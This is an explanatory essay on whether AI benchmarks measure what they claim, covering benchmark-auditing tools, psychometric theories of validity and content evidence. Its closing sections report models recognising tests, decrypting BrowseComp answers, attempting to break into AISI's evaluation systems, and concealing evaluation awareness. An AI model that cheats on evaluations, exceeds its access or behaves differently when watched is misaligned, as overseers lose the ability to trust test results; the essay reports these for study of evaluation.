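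The static audit probably undercounts faults in coding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged at most 57 of the 500 tasks, even counting minor issues, so it must have missed at least 25 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. On SWE-Bench Pro, it found major issues in 12 percent of tasks, while OpenAI judged 27 to 34 percent broken. Some of the difference may come from OpenAI using a broader definition of "broken".

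The 42.2 percent for safety and alignment is much less certain, because none of the 12 benchmarks in the hand check came from that group. The rate also varies widely within the group. Three of its 22 benchmarks (BenchmarkCards, PrefCleanBench and SeCodePLT) together had major issues in 488 of their 516 tasks, while SAGE-Eval had them in 6 of 200. Without those three, the group's rate is about 34 percent. When nearly every task in a benchmark has a major issue, the likely cause is a shared fault or a benchmark that doesn't suit the auditor's rubric.

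Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks with inherently subjective scoring, because the auditor needs a verifiable answer to compare with the question. The rates therefore can't be extended to benchmarks in which people judge the quality of a response. More importantly, the rubric defines a finding as a gap between the question and the tests. It doesn't cover whether the tasks in a safety benchmark have anything to do with safety, so a low rate of findings wouldn't be evidence that they do.

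### Cross-checking the parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a similar tool with a simpler design. It uses a single structured prompt to have a model compare a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment. BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped to validate the tasks. One task asks for a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a text code for chemical structures, but the script searches the answer for names such as "Foscarnet", so a model that follows the instructions fails.

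Tu and colleagues suspect that experts miss such faults because they know their own solutions too well to notice what the instructions leave out.

They also tested BenchGuard on 50 tasks from the bioinformatics benchmark BIXBench, in which experts had independently corrected 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly. Auto Benchmark Audit, using the same model, found 15, so the two designs performed about equally well. Pooling the findings of five models made more difference. Together they found 20 of the issues, for less than $15.

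The pooled models also produced 383 findings, including duplicates, for someone to read. Many matched none of the experts' corrections but were not necessarily false alarms. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples that aren't mentioned in the instructions. All five models flagged this, but the experts hadn't marked it. For this reason, Tu and colleagues describe their match rate as agreement with the experts, not true precision.

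### Running attempts with known results

A scorer can also be tested by running it on attempts already known to be correct or incorrect. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas*, which mainly presents a tool that writes scorers automatically. They wanted to judge the tool's scorers against benchmarks' official ones, so they first had to find out where the official ones could be trusted.

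| Attempt | How it is made | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The benchmark's own solution | Accept |
| No-op | Nothing at all | Reject |
| Near-miss | The reference with a step missing or a value changed | Reject |
| Equivalent | The reference plus a harmless extra step | Accept |

A person examined every unexpected verdict to decide whether the error was in the scorer or the attempt. On some benchmarks the researchers also repeated each run three times and deleted individual checks from the scorer to see whether any verdict changed.

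On tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, the scorer judged every attempt correctly on 89 of 146 tasks. It accepted at least one near-miss on 33 others. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison, and on 23 it received full marks. Zhu and colleagues reported this fault in 2025, and it was still present in 2026.

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, gave full marks on 36 of 106 tasks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed. MCP-Atlas uses a model as its judge, and on 72 of 500 tasks the judge gave different verdicts on the same input in two runs.

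Zhang and colleagues found lenient scoring more often than strict scoring overall, whereas OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified found mostly strict tests. The choice of cases probably explains much of this difference. OpenAI reviewed problems that a model often failed, so it found strict tests but missed lenient ones, which let models pass. Zhang and colleagues deliberately submitted wrong attempts, which exposes lenient scoring.

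Running the scorer also helps separate real faults from plausible ones. A model read the scoring programs of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 remained. The researchers tested 70 by running the scorers. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2, and the other 32 tests were inconclusive or failed to run. In one confirmed fault, a scorer for survival analysis accepted a solution with random numbers in place of the survival times.

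Zhang and colleagues say that a scorer must pass their tests to be trusted, but that passing is not sufficient, because an agent may give a kind of wrong answer that nobody thought to try.

### A sound item that misses its target

Suppose a battery meant to measure honesty includes this yes-or-no item: "A salesperson believes that a herbal supplement does not cure diabetes. Is it wrong for the salesperson to tell a customer that it does?" The keyed answer is "yes".

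The item is sound, since competent readers would agree on the answer without seeing the key. The scorer accepts "yes" and "Yes, it is wrong", and it rejects "no" and an empty response. Auto Benchmark Audit would find no gap between question and scoring. The item is also about honesty, so a reviewer might well approve it.

But the question tests whether a model knows that lying is wrong. A model can know this and still lie, so the question doesn't measure honesty as the battery defines it. A model that lied under pressure in 140 of 200 scenes could still answer 200 questions like this one correctly.

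Here the items, keys and scorer all stay the same and only the claim about the score changes, whereas the same-form argument kept a battery's form and changed its items. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model knows common moral rules, but poor evidence that it follows them. The key is correct under either claim, so its correctness can't show which claim the score supports. To find out whether the score is evidence of honesty, an evaluator would have to compare it with what the models do when they have a reason to lie.

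## Three accounts of what it means to measure a construct

A battery of well-written questions about whether lying is wrong doesn't measure honesty. Deciding what would measure it requires an account of measurement, and psychometricians have three main ones. On the *network account*, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other things, and a test measures it if the scores show those relations. On the *inferential account*, evaluators ask whether evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the scores. On the *causal account*, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

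Suppose researchers claim that a battery of number sequences, syllogisms and planning puzzles measures reasoning in language models. The same results could support that claim, leave it open or refute it, depending on the account of measurement.

### A place in a network

According to Cronbach and Meehl, scientists explain a theoretical term by stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the interlocking system of laws a *nomological network*. A law can be just a statistical tendency, and it may connect two observable quantities, a construct and an observable, or two constructs. A construct belongs in science only if at least some of the laws in its network involve observables.

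For example, their imaginary anxiety test correlates with sweating palms, and also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Of four groups, patients with an anxiety diagnosis have the highest average score and those with a psychopathic personality have the lowest. The test's correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which makes it fairly safe to reject the idea that it measures academic ambition instead. These results support the claim that the test measures anxiety, because the theory of anxiety can explain the correlations that were found and doesn't predict any that were missing.

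The best argument for the account is that it lets researchers start with an imperfect measure and even replace it with a better one. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury thermometer readings agreed with touch only roughly, but they were more consistent, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why mercury expands, and people no longer check thermometers against touch. Research on reasoning could similarly start from rough expert judgement and arrive at a test that researchers can use to correct that judgement.

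When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the result alone doesn't show which. Cronbach and Meehl let a test's developer blame the theory, but only if the developer then works with a better theory. People who use the test to make decisions should treat sound negative evidence as a reason to stop using it.

The main objection is that a loose network fits too many constructs. If reasoning is described only as rising with working memory and being unrelated to emotional intelligence, familiarity with puzzles might fit the description equally well. Freiesleben's *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) quotes Denny Borsboom and colleagues, the main defenders of the causal account, as saying that "few, if any" theoretical terms in psychology can be identified unambiguously in this way. Cronbach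 and Meehl accept that an incomplete network leaves a construct vague, and they expect further research to sharpen it. But according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists test networks as the 1955 paper recommends, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Conclusions drawn from scores

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not a test. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, made this idea central to his account. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. The interpretation therefore determines which influences on scores count as a nuisance. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might distort a test of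 mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct defined in American teaching standards.

Michael Kane turned the idea into a procedure. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he complained that the professional literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing among them, which encouraged testers to collect whatever was easiest. He asks testers to set out the inferences and assumptions that lead from a score to a conclusion or decision (the *interpretive argument*), and then to evaluate them, concentrating on the most doubtful (the *validity argument*).

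In his example, a college uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. Even if the test measures algebra well, the policy also depends on the assumptions that calculus requires this algebra, that the pass mark is in the right place and that the remedial course works. If the remedial course teaches nothing, the college has no reason to send anyone to it, however accurate the scores are. The approach's great strength is that it exposes such hidden assumptions. It also lets the burden of proof depend on how a test is used. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* explains that a test that controls access to a school needs stronger evidence than one used only in research.

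Freiesleben reports that critics find this conception of validity too broad because it mixes measurement with ethics and practical effects, which leaves it unclear where validity is established. He adds that it offers little help in working out what a construct is. An employer could have excellent evidence that models with high scores on the puzzle battery write better project plans and still not know whether reasoning explains the difference.

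### An attribute that causes the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) replaces all this with two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes.

The case for requiring a cause is that measurement, unlike correlation, has a direction, from the attribute to the score. Newer language models tend to score higher on reasoning benchmarks, so release dates correlate with scores, but a release date doesn't measure reasoning. A thermometer reading is informative about temperature because the temperature produced it. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to examine how an attribute affects scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes.

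The conditions are easy to meet in one respect, because the attribute needn't be the only cause. In the equation Y = λθ + γN + z, they hold if θ is a real attribute and λ, read as a causal effect, isn't zero. A strict answer template roughly halved one small model's score on GSM8K, but GSM8K with that template could still be a valid, though poor, test of arithmetic reasoning. For Messick, by contrast, construct-irrelevant variance is always a source of invalidity, and *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) describes validity as "a matter of degree, not all or none".

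The existence condition is much harder to meet, and it draws the main objection. A model might solve number sequences by one method, syllogisms by another and planning puzzles by a third. "Reasoning" would then be a name for its average success, which can't cause the results it summarises.

### Three verdicts on one battery

The table shows how the accounts would treat three possible findings about the puzzle battery.

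| Finding | Network account | Inferential account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores relate to other tests as theory predicts, but nobody knows what in the models produces them | The evidence favours the claim | The evidence favours conclusions that rest on those relations | The claim remains open |
| One internal mechanism, which researchers have independent grounds to call reasoning, drives the scores, but they don't rise with working memory as predicted | The battery or the network needs revision | The answer depends on whether the conclusion relies on the failed prediction | The battery measures reasoning |
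| Models use a separate method for each type of puzzle, but all the predicted relations hold, including one with success at planning projects | The evidence favours the claim | The scores can guide the choice of a model for planning, but don't justify claims about one general ability | The battery doesn't measure reasoning, if that means a single attribute |

Contamination seems to favour the causal account. Suppose some models were trained on more puzzle books than others, and the books also cover working-memory tests. Scores on both kinds of test would rise together, as the theory predicts, but the cause would be recall. A supporter of the network account can reply that the network should also have included the prediction that scores hold up when the questions are reworded, a test the contaminated models would have failed. Supporters of all three accounts would have good reason to run the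 rewording test. They would still disagree about a battery that passed every such test while the mechanism behind its scores remained unknown.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben argues that the network account is the best available basis for research on the capabilities of language models. His argument has five premises:

1. People interpret "reasoning" in a model as they would in a person, and expect related abilities to come with it. Researchers who use the word therefore need an account that gives it a definite meaning.
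2. The causal account requires strong evidence that reasoning exists in the model and produces its scores. Nobody has that evidence.
3. If defenders of the causal account identify reasoning with behaviour instead, they lose the causes, because success at one kind of task doesn't generally cause success at another. They are left with statistical relations, which the network account already describes.
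4. The inferential account doesn't explain what a complex construct is. Kane himself says that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network.
5. A network gives a construct meaning without any claim that it exists inside the model.

For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted model of human cognitive abilities. Researchers would draw the network, placing narrow tasks such as sequence continuation under reasoning and linking reasoning to abilities such as working memory. They would then build a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. Across many models, they would check that this score rises with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. If either check failed, they would revise the benchmarks or the network. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers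 are only beginning to validate them rigorously.

Defenders of the causal account can answer premise 2 with mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal components of a model produce its behaviour. Freiesleben replies that the results so far mainly concern narrow matters, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and that nobody has found a robust mapping for anything as broad as reasoning. This is a fair description of the evidence he cites, but it doesn't refute the causal account. If nobody can find the cause of the scores, nobody knows whether the battery is valid, but the account's definition of validity may still be correct. Models also suit causal research better than people do, because a researcher can alter a model's internal activity and give it the same item again. Researchers might validate a test of addition this way long before they could validate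 a test of reasoning.

He considers it too restrictive to stop talking about measuring capabilities in the meantime, because capability terms help people describe and predict what models do. But a defender of the causal account could agree that these terms are useful and still deny that the battery measures anything.

A different reply to premise 4 is that Kane already lists theory-based inferences among the possible steps of an interpretive argument. On his approach, the argument includes a network when its conclusion concerns a theoretical construct, but may not need one for other conclusions. Freiesleben partly agrees. He mentions proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary, and expects the inferential account to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of scores.

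The most serious difficulty is choosing the network. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how abilities vary together among people. Models differ from one another for other reasons, such as size and training data, so we have no particular reason to expect their abilities to correlate in the same way. Some studies suggest that models reason very well despite poor working memory. This conflicts with the human network, but it might just be how models work. Freiesleben acknowledges that the theory may not transfer to models, and defends it as a starting point because it keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to how readers will understand the word.

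He also makes the good practical point that AI researchers could build the detailed networks that psychology lacks. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, but running another benchmark on the same models is easy. His argument is more convincing as advice on where to begin than as a theory of what measurement is.

### Five sources of evidence

Testers in education and psychology can collect evidence without first settling this dispute. Their main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American associations, of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, publish it jointly, and the current edition dates from 2014. Bandalos (2018) says in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that it is widely considered one of the most authoritative sources on measurement in the social sciences.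 The *Standards* define validity as how well evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for proposed uses, which is close to Messick's account. According to *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments*, they also recommend an argument-based approach like Kane's.

The *Standards* distinguish five sources of validity evidence. For the puzzle battery, each would answer a different question:

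- **Test content:** Do the puzzles cover the important kinds of reasoning?
- **Response processes:** Do models reach their answers by reasoning, or by recall or guessing?
- **Internal structure:** Do results on the sequences, syllogisms and planning puzzles relate to each other as the theory predicts?
- **Relations to other variables:** Do scores agree with other reasoning tests and with success at work that needs reasoning?
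- **Consequences of testing:** What happens when people act on the scores?

Supporters of the causal account would give most weight to response processes, while supporters of the network account would emphasise internal structure and relations to other variables. Messick gives a similar list of six aspects, with generalisability as a separate entry.

### Why consequences are disputed

Consequences are the odd item on the list, because they usually come after the measurement. Messick includes them because he thinks the outcomes of using a test both depend on what its scores mean and contribute to that meaning. If a company uses the puzzle battery to choose planning software and the top-scoring models plan badly, their failure is evidence about what the scores mean. Thinking about consequences in advance also helps testers decide which side effects to look for.

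He treats only some bad outcomes as faults in the test. If a company rejects a capable model because the model omitted an answer template, the harm comes from construct-irrelevant variance and is a measurement problem. If the scores are accurate and the company uses them to justify dismissing its human planners, the harm is a matter of social policy.

Critics question whether the second case concerns validity at all. On the causal account, a test measures reasoning if differences in reasoning produce differences in scores, whether or not anyone loses a job. This seems right about the meaning of "measure", but evaluators still can't ignore consequences, because using a test can change what its scores reflect. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers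 who train against a poor benchmark may only be "teaching to the test". If developers trained their models on puzzles like those in the battery, its scores could rise without any improvement in reasoning. Supporters of the causal account would also want to know about this, since the cause of the scores would have changed. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether harm from accurate scores counts against a test's validity or only against the decision to use it.

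### A chain of inferences for SWE-bench Verified

Kane's approach is easiest to apply as a chain of inferences, and the common version has four. *Validity argument for the VELC Test® score interpretations and uses*, a language-testing study, traces this version to a 1999 paper by Kane, Crooks and Cohen. Suppose a company wants to use SWE-bench Verified scores to decide whether a coding agent may merge its own changes without human review.

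| Inference | From | To | Main assumption | Do form checks support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The agent's code change | A pass or fail | The tests accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones | In part |
| Generalisation | Results on 500 issues | Expected results on similar issues | The issues represent the wider set, and a rerun would give similar results | No |
| Extrapolation | Passing tests | Writing changes that maintainers would accept | The tests reflect what maintainers care about | No |
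| Decision | The expected acceptance rate | Merging without review | The time saved is worth more than the damage from bad changes | No |

Form checks support only part of the scoring inference. They can confirm that every change ran and that each verdict is attached to the right issue, but not that the verdict is correct. That depends on item soundness, which OpenAI's review found the benchmark lacked.

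A completeness check doesn't support generalisation. All the issues come from open-source Python projects, so even a complete set of results doesn't show how the agent would do on a company's private Java code.

Extrapolation looks weakest for this purpose because the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many of the passing changes. The decision also depends on assumptions about how much harm a bad change would do, which no benchmark score can test. A bad change to a hobby website may waste an hour, while one to a payment system could do far more harm.

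The conclusion can't be more certain than the least certain inference it depends on. If a company is 90 percent sure of the scoring and 50 percent sure of the extrapolation, it can't be more than 50 percent sure that every inference holds, even if it perfects the form checks.

The chain contains no construct, because the company only wants to know what the agent will do. If the company claimed that the agent "reasons about software", it would need a further, theory-based inference from the scores to reasoning. Evidence for that inference could come from a network or from a causal explanation of the agent's success, so the other two accounts would then become relevant.

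### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues apply similar thinking to AI benchmarks. They first ask whether a claim concerns a construct or a *criterion*, which evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook. They then compare the claim with what the benchmark measured, and require more evidence when the gap between the two is larger.

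Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table lists four claims that someone might base on a high score.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence in the GPQA paper |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences | Good coverage of topics, and similar results in other settings | Experts wrote the questions and outperform non-experts, but some topics may be missing and there is no comparison with other science tests |
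| The model can answer scientific questions in general | The same, plus evidence that GPQA scores predict this wider ability | There are scores from human experts, but no correlations with real graduate exams or later performance |
| The model can diagnose patients accurately | The same kinds of evidence for diagnosis or, if prediction can't be tested directly, a network linking scientific and medical reasoning | There is no evidence about diagnosis and no such network |
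| The model has a general ability to reason | All of these kinds of evidence where available, plus evidence that scores reflect the structure of reasoning, agree with other reasoning tests and don't merely reflect knowledge | There are no correlations with other reasoning tests, and the separation of reasoning from knowledge and memory is uncertain |

The last column covers only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings of that evidence subjective. They also say that AI constructs still lack an explicit network, which makes claims like the last one especially hard to support.

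An advantage of this method is that a benchmark can fail to support a broad claim and still support a narrow one. GPQA scores may be weak evidence of general reasoning but good evidence that a model can answer similar questions. If scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predict scores on university algebra, a university could use them to make that prediction without deciding whether they reflect reasoning or pattern recognition.

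Salaudeen and colleagues also require more evidence when the possible harm is greater. A claim about reasoning needs stringent evidence and independent replication if hospitals will rely on it to decide which patients to treat first, but much less evidence if the model will only play puzzle games. This is sensible advice about when to act on a score. On the causal account, though, the setting doesn't affect whether the battery measures reasoning, only how sure users need to be that it does.

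## Evidence from what the items cover and how models answer them

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a battery by reading its items and watching how models answer them, before comparing its scores with anything else. The *Standards* calls the first evidence based on test content and the second evidence based on response processes. Neither requires a large sample of models, and either alone can be enough to reject an interpretation of the scores.

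### From a word to a set of items

People use words like "honesty" and "mathematical ability" in several senses, so designers have to choose one before anyone can judge whether the items fit it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises the steps that Hanna Wallach and colleagues set out in 2025. Designers start with the *background concept*, which is the whole range of things people mean by the word, and choose a definition for their purpose, called the *systematised concept*. They then build the *measurement instrument*, in this case the battery, and use it to obtain *measurements*. In Branford and Kraft's example, software engineers who ask about a model's mathematical ability want to know how accurate it will be in their application, while cognitive scientists want to compare it with human thinking. Both groups start with the same background concept, but they need different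 definitions and probably different batteries.

Keeping the steps apart helps to locate a disagreement. The imaginary honesty battery, for instance, never tests whether a model discloses its own mistakes. Its designers defined honesty as not asserting what one believes to be false, and keeping quiet isn't asserting anything, so the omission fits their definition. A critic who objects to this gap is objecting to the definition, and to calling the result "honesty" without qualification. If the critic objects instead that every scene involves a salesperson, the items have to change but the definition doesn't.

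Once the designers have a definition, they can collect content evidence in four steps:

1. They state the construct's boundaries. Lies count, for example, but honest mistakes and silence don't.
2. They list its *facets*, the respects in which cases differ that might affect the result. For honesty, these could include who is pressing the model to lie and how long the task lasts.
3. They sample items for each combination. Four sources of pressure and three lengths of task make 12 combinations, so a battery of 200 items would have 16 or 17 for each.
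4. They ask experts who didn't write the items whether each one fits the definition, and whether anything is missing.

### Counting expert votes

The American psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to score the fourth step in 1975, for tests that employers give to job applicants. Each member of a panel says whether the skill an item measures is essential to the job, useful but not essential, or not necessary. For an AI battery, the panel can judge items against the definition of the construct instead. The *content validity ratio* for an item is

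CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of panellists and nₑ is the number who chose "essential". It runs from −1, when nobody did, to +1, when everybody did, and it is 0 when exactly half did. A panel of ten might vote on four candidate items for the honesty battery like this:

| Item | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| A model under orders to close a sale has to say whether a herbal supplement cures diabetes | 9 | (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8 |
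| A model has to say whether it ran a test that it skipped | 8 | (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6 |
| A model has to say whether it is wrong for a salesperson to lie | 5 | (5 − 5)/5 = 0 |
| A model has to say whether Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0 | (0 − 5)/5 = −1 |

Lawshe published minimum values that a panel would be unlikely to reach by chance. For ten panellists the minimum is 0.62, so an item needs nine votes, and the question about the skipped test falls just short. If the panellists decided by tossing coins, nine or more would choose "essential" for about 1 percent of items, or about two items in a battery of 200.

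Agreement beyond chance is only weak evidence that the panel is right, though. Ten engineers from the same laboratory could agree on every item because they share a mistaken idea of honesty. The ratio also covers only items already in the battery, so the designers also have to ask the panel what is missing.

### Sorting items without the labels

The vote on the third item in the table is optimistic, because panellists who have just read the heading "honesty" might well approve it. In *blind sorting*, the organiser removes the headings, labels and file names from the items, mixes them with items written for other constructs, and gives the judges a definition of each construct. Each judge then works alone, assigning every item to one of the constructs or to "none of these".

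Suppose eight judges sort 40 items from the honesty battery, mixed with items on general knowledge and on moral rules. Of their 320 decisions about the honesty items, 200 put the item under honesty, 90 under moral rules and 30 elsewhere. The hit rate is 62.5 percent, against 25 percent for judges choosing at random among the four options. More usefully, three quarters of the wrong decisions put the item under moral rules, so the designers know what to look for when they rewrite the misplaced items.

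The result depends on which alternatives the organiser offers. Without a definition for moral rules, most of those 90 decisions might have gone to honesty. Judges can also sort items only by what they seem to require. Nearly everyone would see a scene with a pushy customer and an obscure medical fact as a test of honesty, but a model might give the false answer because it doesn't know the fact, and sorting can't reveal that.

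### Searching for missing facets

Convening a panel takes time, and people who use a benchmark often care about a facet its designers never thought of. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for such cases. A user types in an intended use, such as programming in Go, and a language model writes three test items for it. The tool then retrieves the existing items closest to them in meaning from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a model removes the obviously irrelevant ones. The search takes about five seconds.

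When Diddee and colleagues changed their search query from Python to Go, they found far fewer items, so a high score for "programming" may be mostly a score for Python. A task called Hindu_Knowledge covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of spiritual texts, which readers couldn't tell from its name. The same search can also reveal disagreement between benchmarks. Some of the models that ranked highest on Hindu_Knowledge came nearly last on retrieved items about the same religion in another format.

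An empty search is stronger evidence of a gap in the benchmarks when the tool searches well. A model acting as judge rated at least partly relevant 89 percent of the top 20 results for broad topics, 84 percent for skills, and 56 percent for specific applications such as winter gardening tips. The standard was lenient, since 30 percent of randomly chosen items also passed for the broad topics. Ten practitioners also checked results, and Diddee and colleagues report that they confirmed the tool's high precision. Recall on topics was only 0.42, although overlapping topics such as high-school and college chemistry lowered it. A user who finds few items on a narrow application should therefore try several wordings before concluding that the benchmarks leave it out.

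### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues looked at how often benchmark designers provide evidence of this sort. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published no later than 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked these by hand, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

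| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offers any evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chooses at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

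Because 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested and some papers gave none, roughly three papers in five lacked an agreed account of what they were measuring. (In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues give 47.8 percent as a share of benchmarks, but their results section makes it a share of definitions.)

The 53.4 percent includes papers that argued for validity without testing it, by only suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. The share with empirical evidence must be lower.

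Some of the coding also required judgement. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.524 would mean that the reviewers gave the same answer 76 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, or 64 percent of the time on a question with four options. This agreement is moderate, so small differences between the percentages are unreliable. The finding that few papers use statistical tests still holds, because the percentage is too low for such disagreements to change the conclusion, and whether a paper uses these tests is presumably easier to code than whether a definition is contested.

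The more important limitation is that the reviewers were coding papers. A benchmark's items may be excellent even if its paper never mentions validity, or wrongly keyed despite a careful discussion of it. The review therefore supports the claim that most papers give readers too little information to judge validity, but showing that the benchmarks themselves fail would require examining their items and scores. Bean and colleagues overlook this distinction in an online summary of the review, which says that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". Branford and Kraft go further and conclude from the missing evidence that many benchmarks are "largely useless". When Bean and colleagues closely examined one benchmark, GSM8K, they found it generally valid for grade-school maths.

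The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything since 2024, so it is a better guide to academic practice than to the tests developers now rely on for their newest models.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Experts who approve an item are predicting that a model will need the construct to answer it. Response-process evidence tests that prediction by looking at how the model reached its answer. Psychologists can ask people to think aloud, and evaluators of AI models can read a model's written reasoning, go through the log of its searches and commands, or use interpretability tools on its internal activity.

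BrowseComp, for instance, tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. An answer obtained that way is not evidence that the model can find obscure information, even if the answer is correct and any panel would have approved the question. It may be decent evidence of other abilities that BrowseComp isn't used to measure.

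AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has seen similar behaviour in its tests of hacking skill. In one test, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to count cases of cheating, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

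Bean and colleagues recommend sorting a model's wrong answers by cause to help check what a test measures. On a reasoning test, finding that most errors are failures of reasoning supports the intended interpretation, but if most come from misread questions or missing facts, the test is partly measuring something else. They also suggest testing any background knowledge separately, so that a model doesn't lose points for reasoning when it only lacked a fact.

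### Taking away part of the item

Logs and written reasoning can be incomplete, and reading thousands of them is slow. A *partial-input control* is quicker. The evaluator removes information that a model should need and checks whether the score falls to the level of guessing. The evaluator can run a reading test without the passage, an image-understanding test without the image, or any multiple-choice test with only the answer options. A model that still does well may have memorised the items, or the right options may stand out by their length or wording.

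Suppose a model gets 80 percent on a reading test with four options per question, and 55 percent when the evaluator removes the passages. Guessing would give 25 percent. If the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions without the passage and guesses the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.55

and k is 0.40. For two questions in five, then, the passage is unnecessary for this model. The 80 percent is a poor estimate of how well it reads.

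The most extreme version uses an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues in effect ran this test on tau-bench's airline tasks, where such an agent outscored one built on GPT-4o.

A control like this shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the model uses it, because the model might still read the passage carefully when it has one. A chance-level score on the control doesn't prove that the model reads properly either, since a model can need the passage and still use it badly, for example by picking the option that repeats the most words from it. Detecting this requires altering the passages, as in the perturbation audits described later.

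The honesty battery needs a different control, which its designers have already run. They asked the questions without the pressure to lie, so that they could tell a lie from a mistake.

### When the model suspects a test

An alignment battery tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, usually by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. People who use the score assume that the model acts during the test as it would in ordinary work. If the model behaves well because it has noticed the test, it can score well without pursuing those goals in ordinary work, even if every item is sound and every response is judged correctly.

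Models now often raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

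A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use, because if a model wondered about tests just as often in real work, any behaviour this prompted would appear there too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examine whether models can tell evaluation from deployment, and whether they sabotage safety research, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

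A model's written output can also understate how often it recognises an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed awareness in 11 percent of interactions. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

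These figures don't show whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which means that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to link awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

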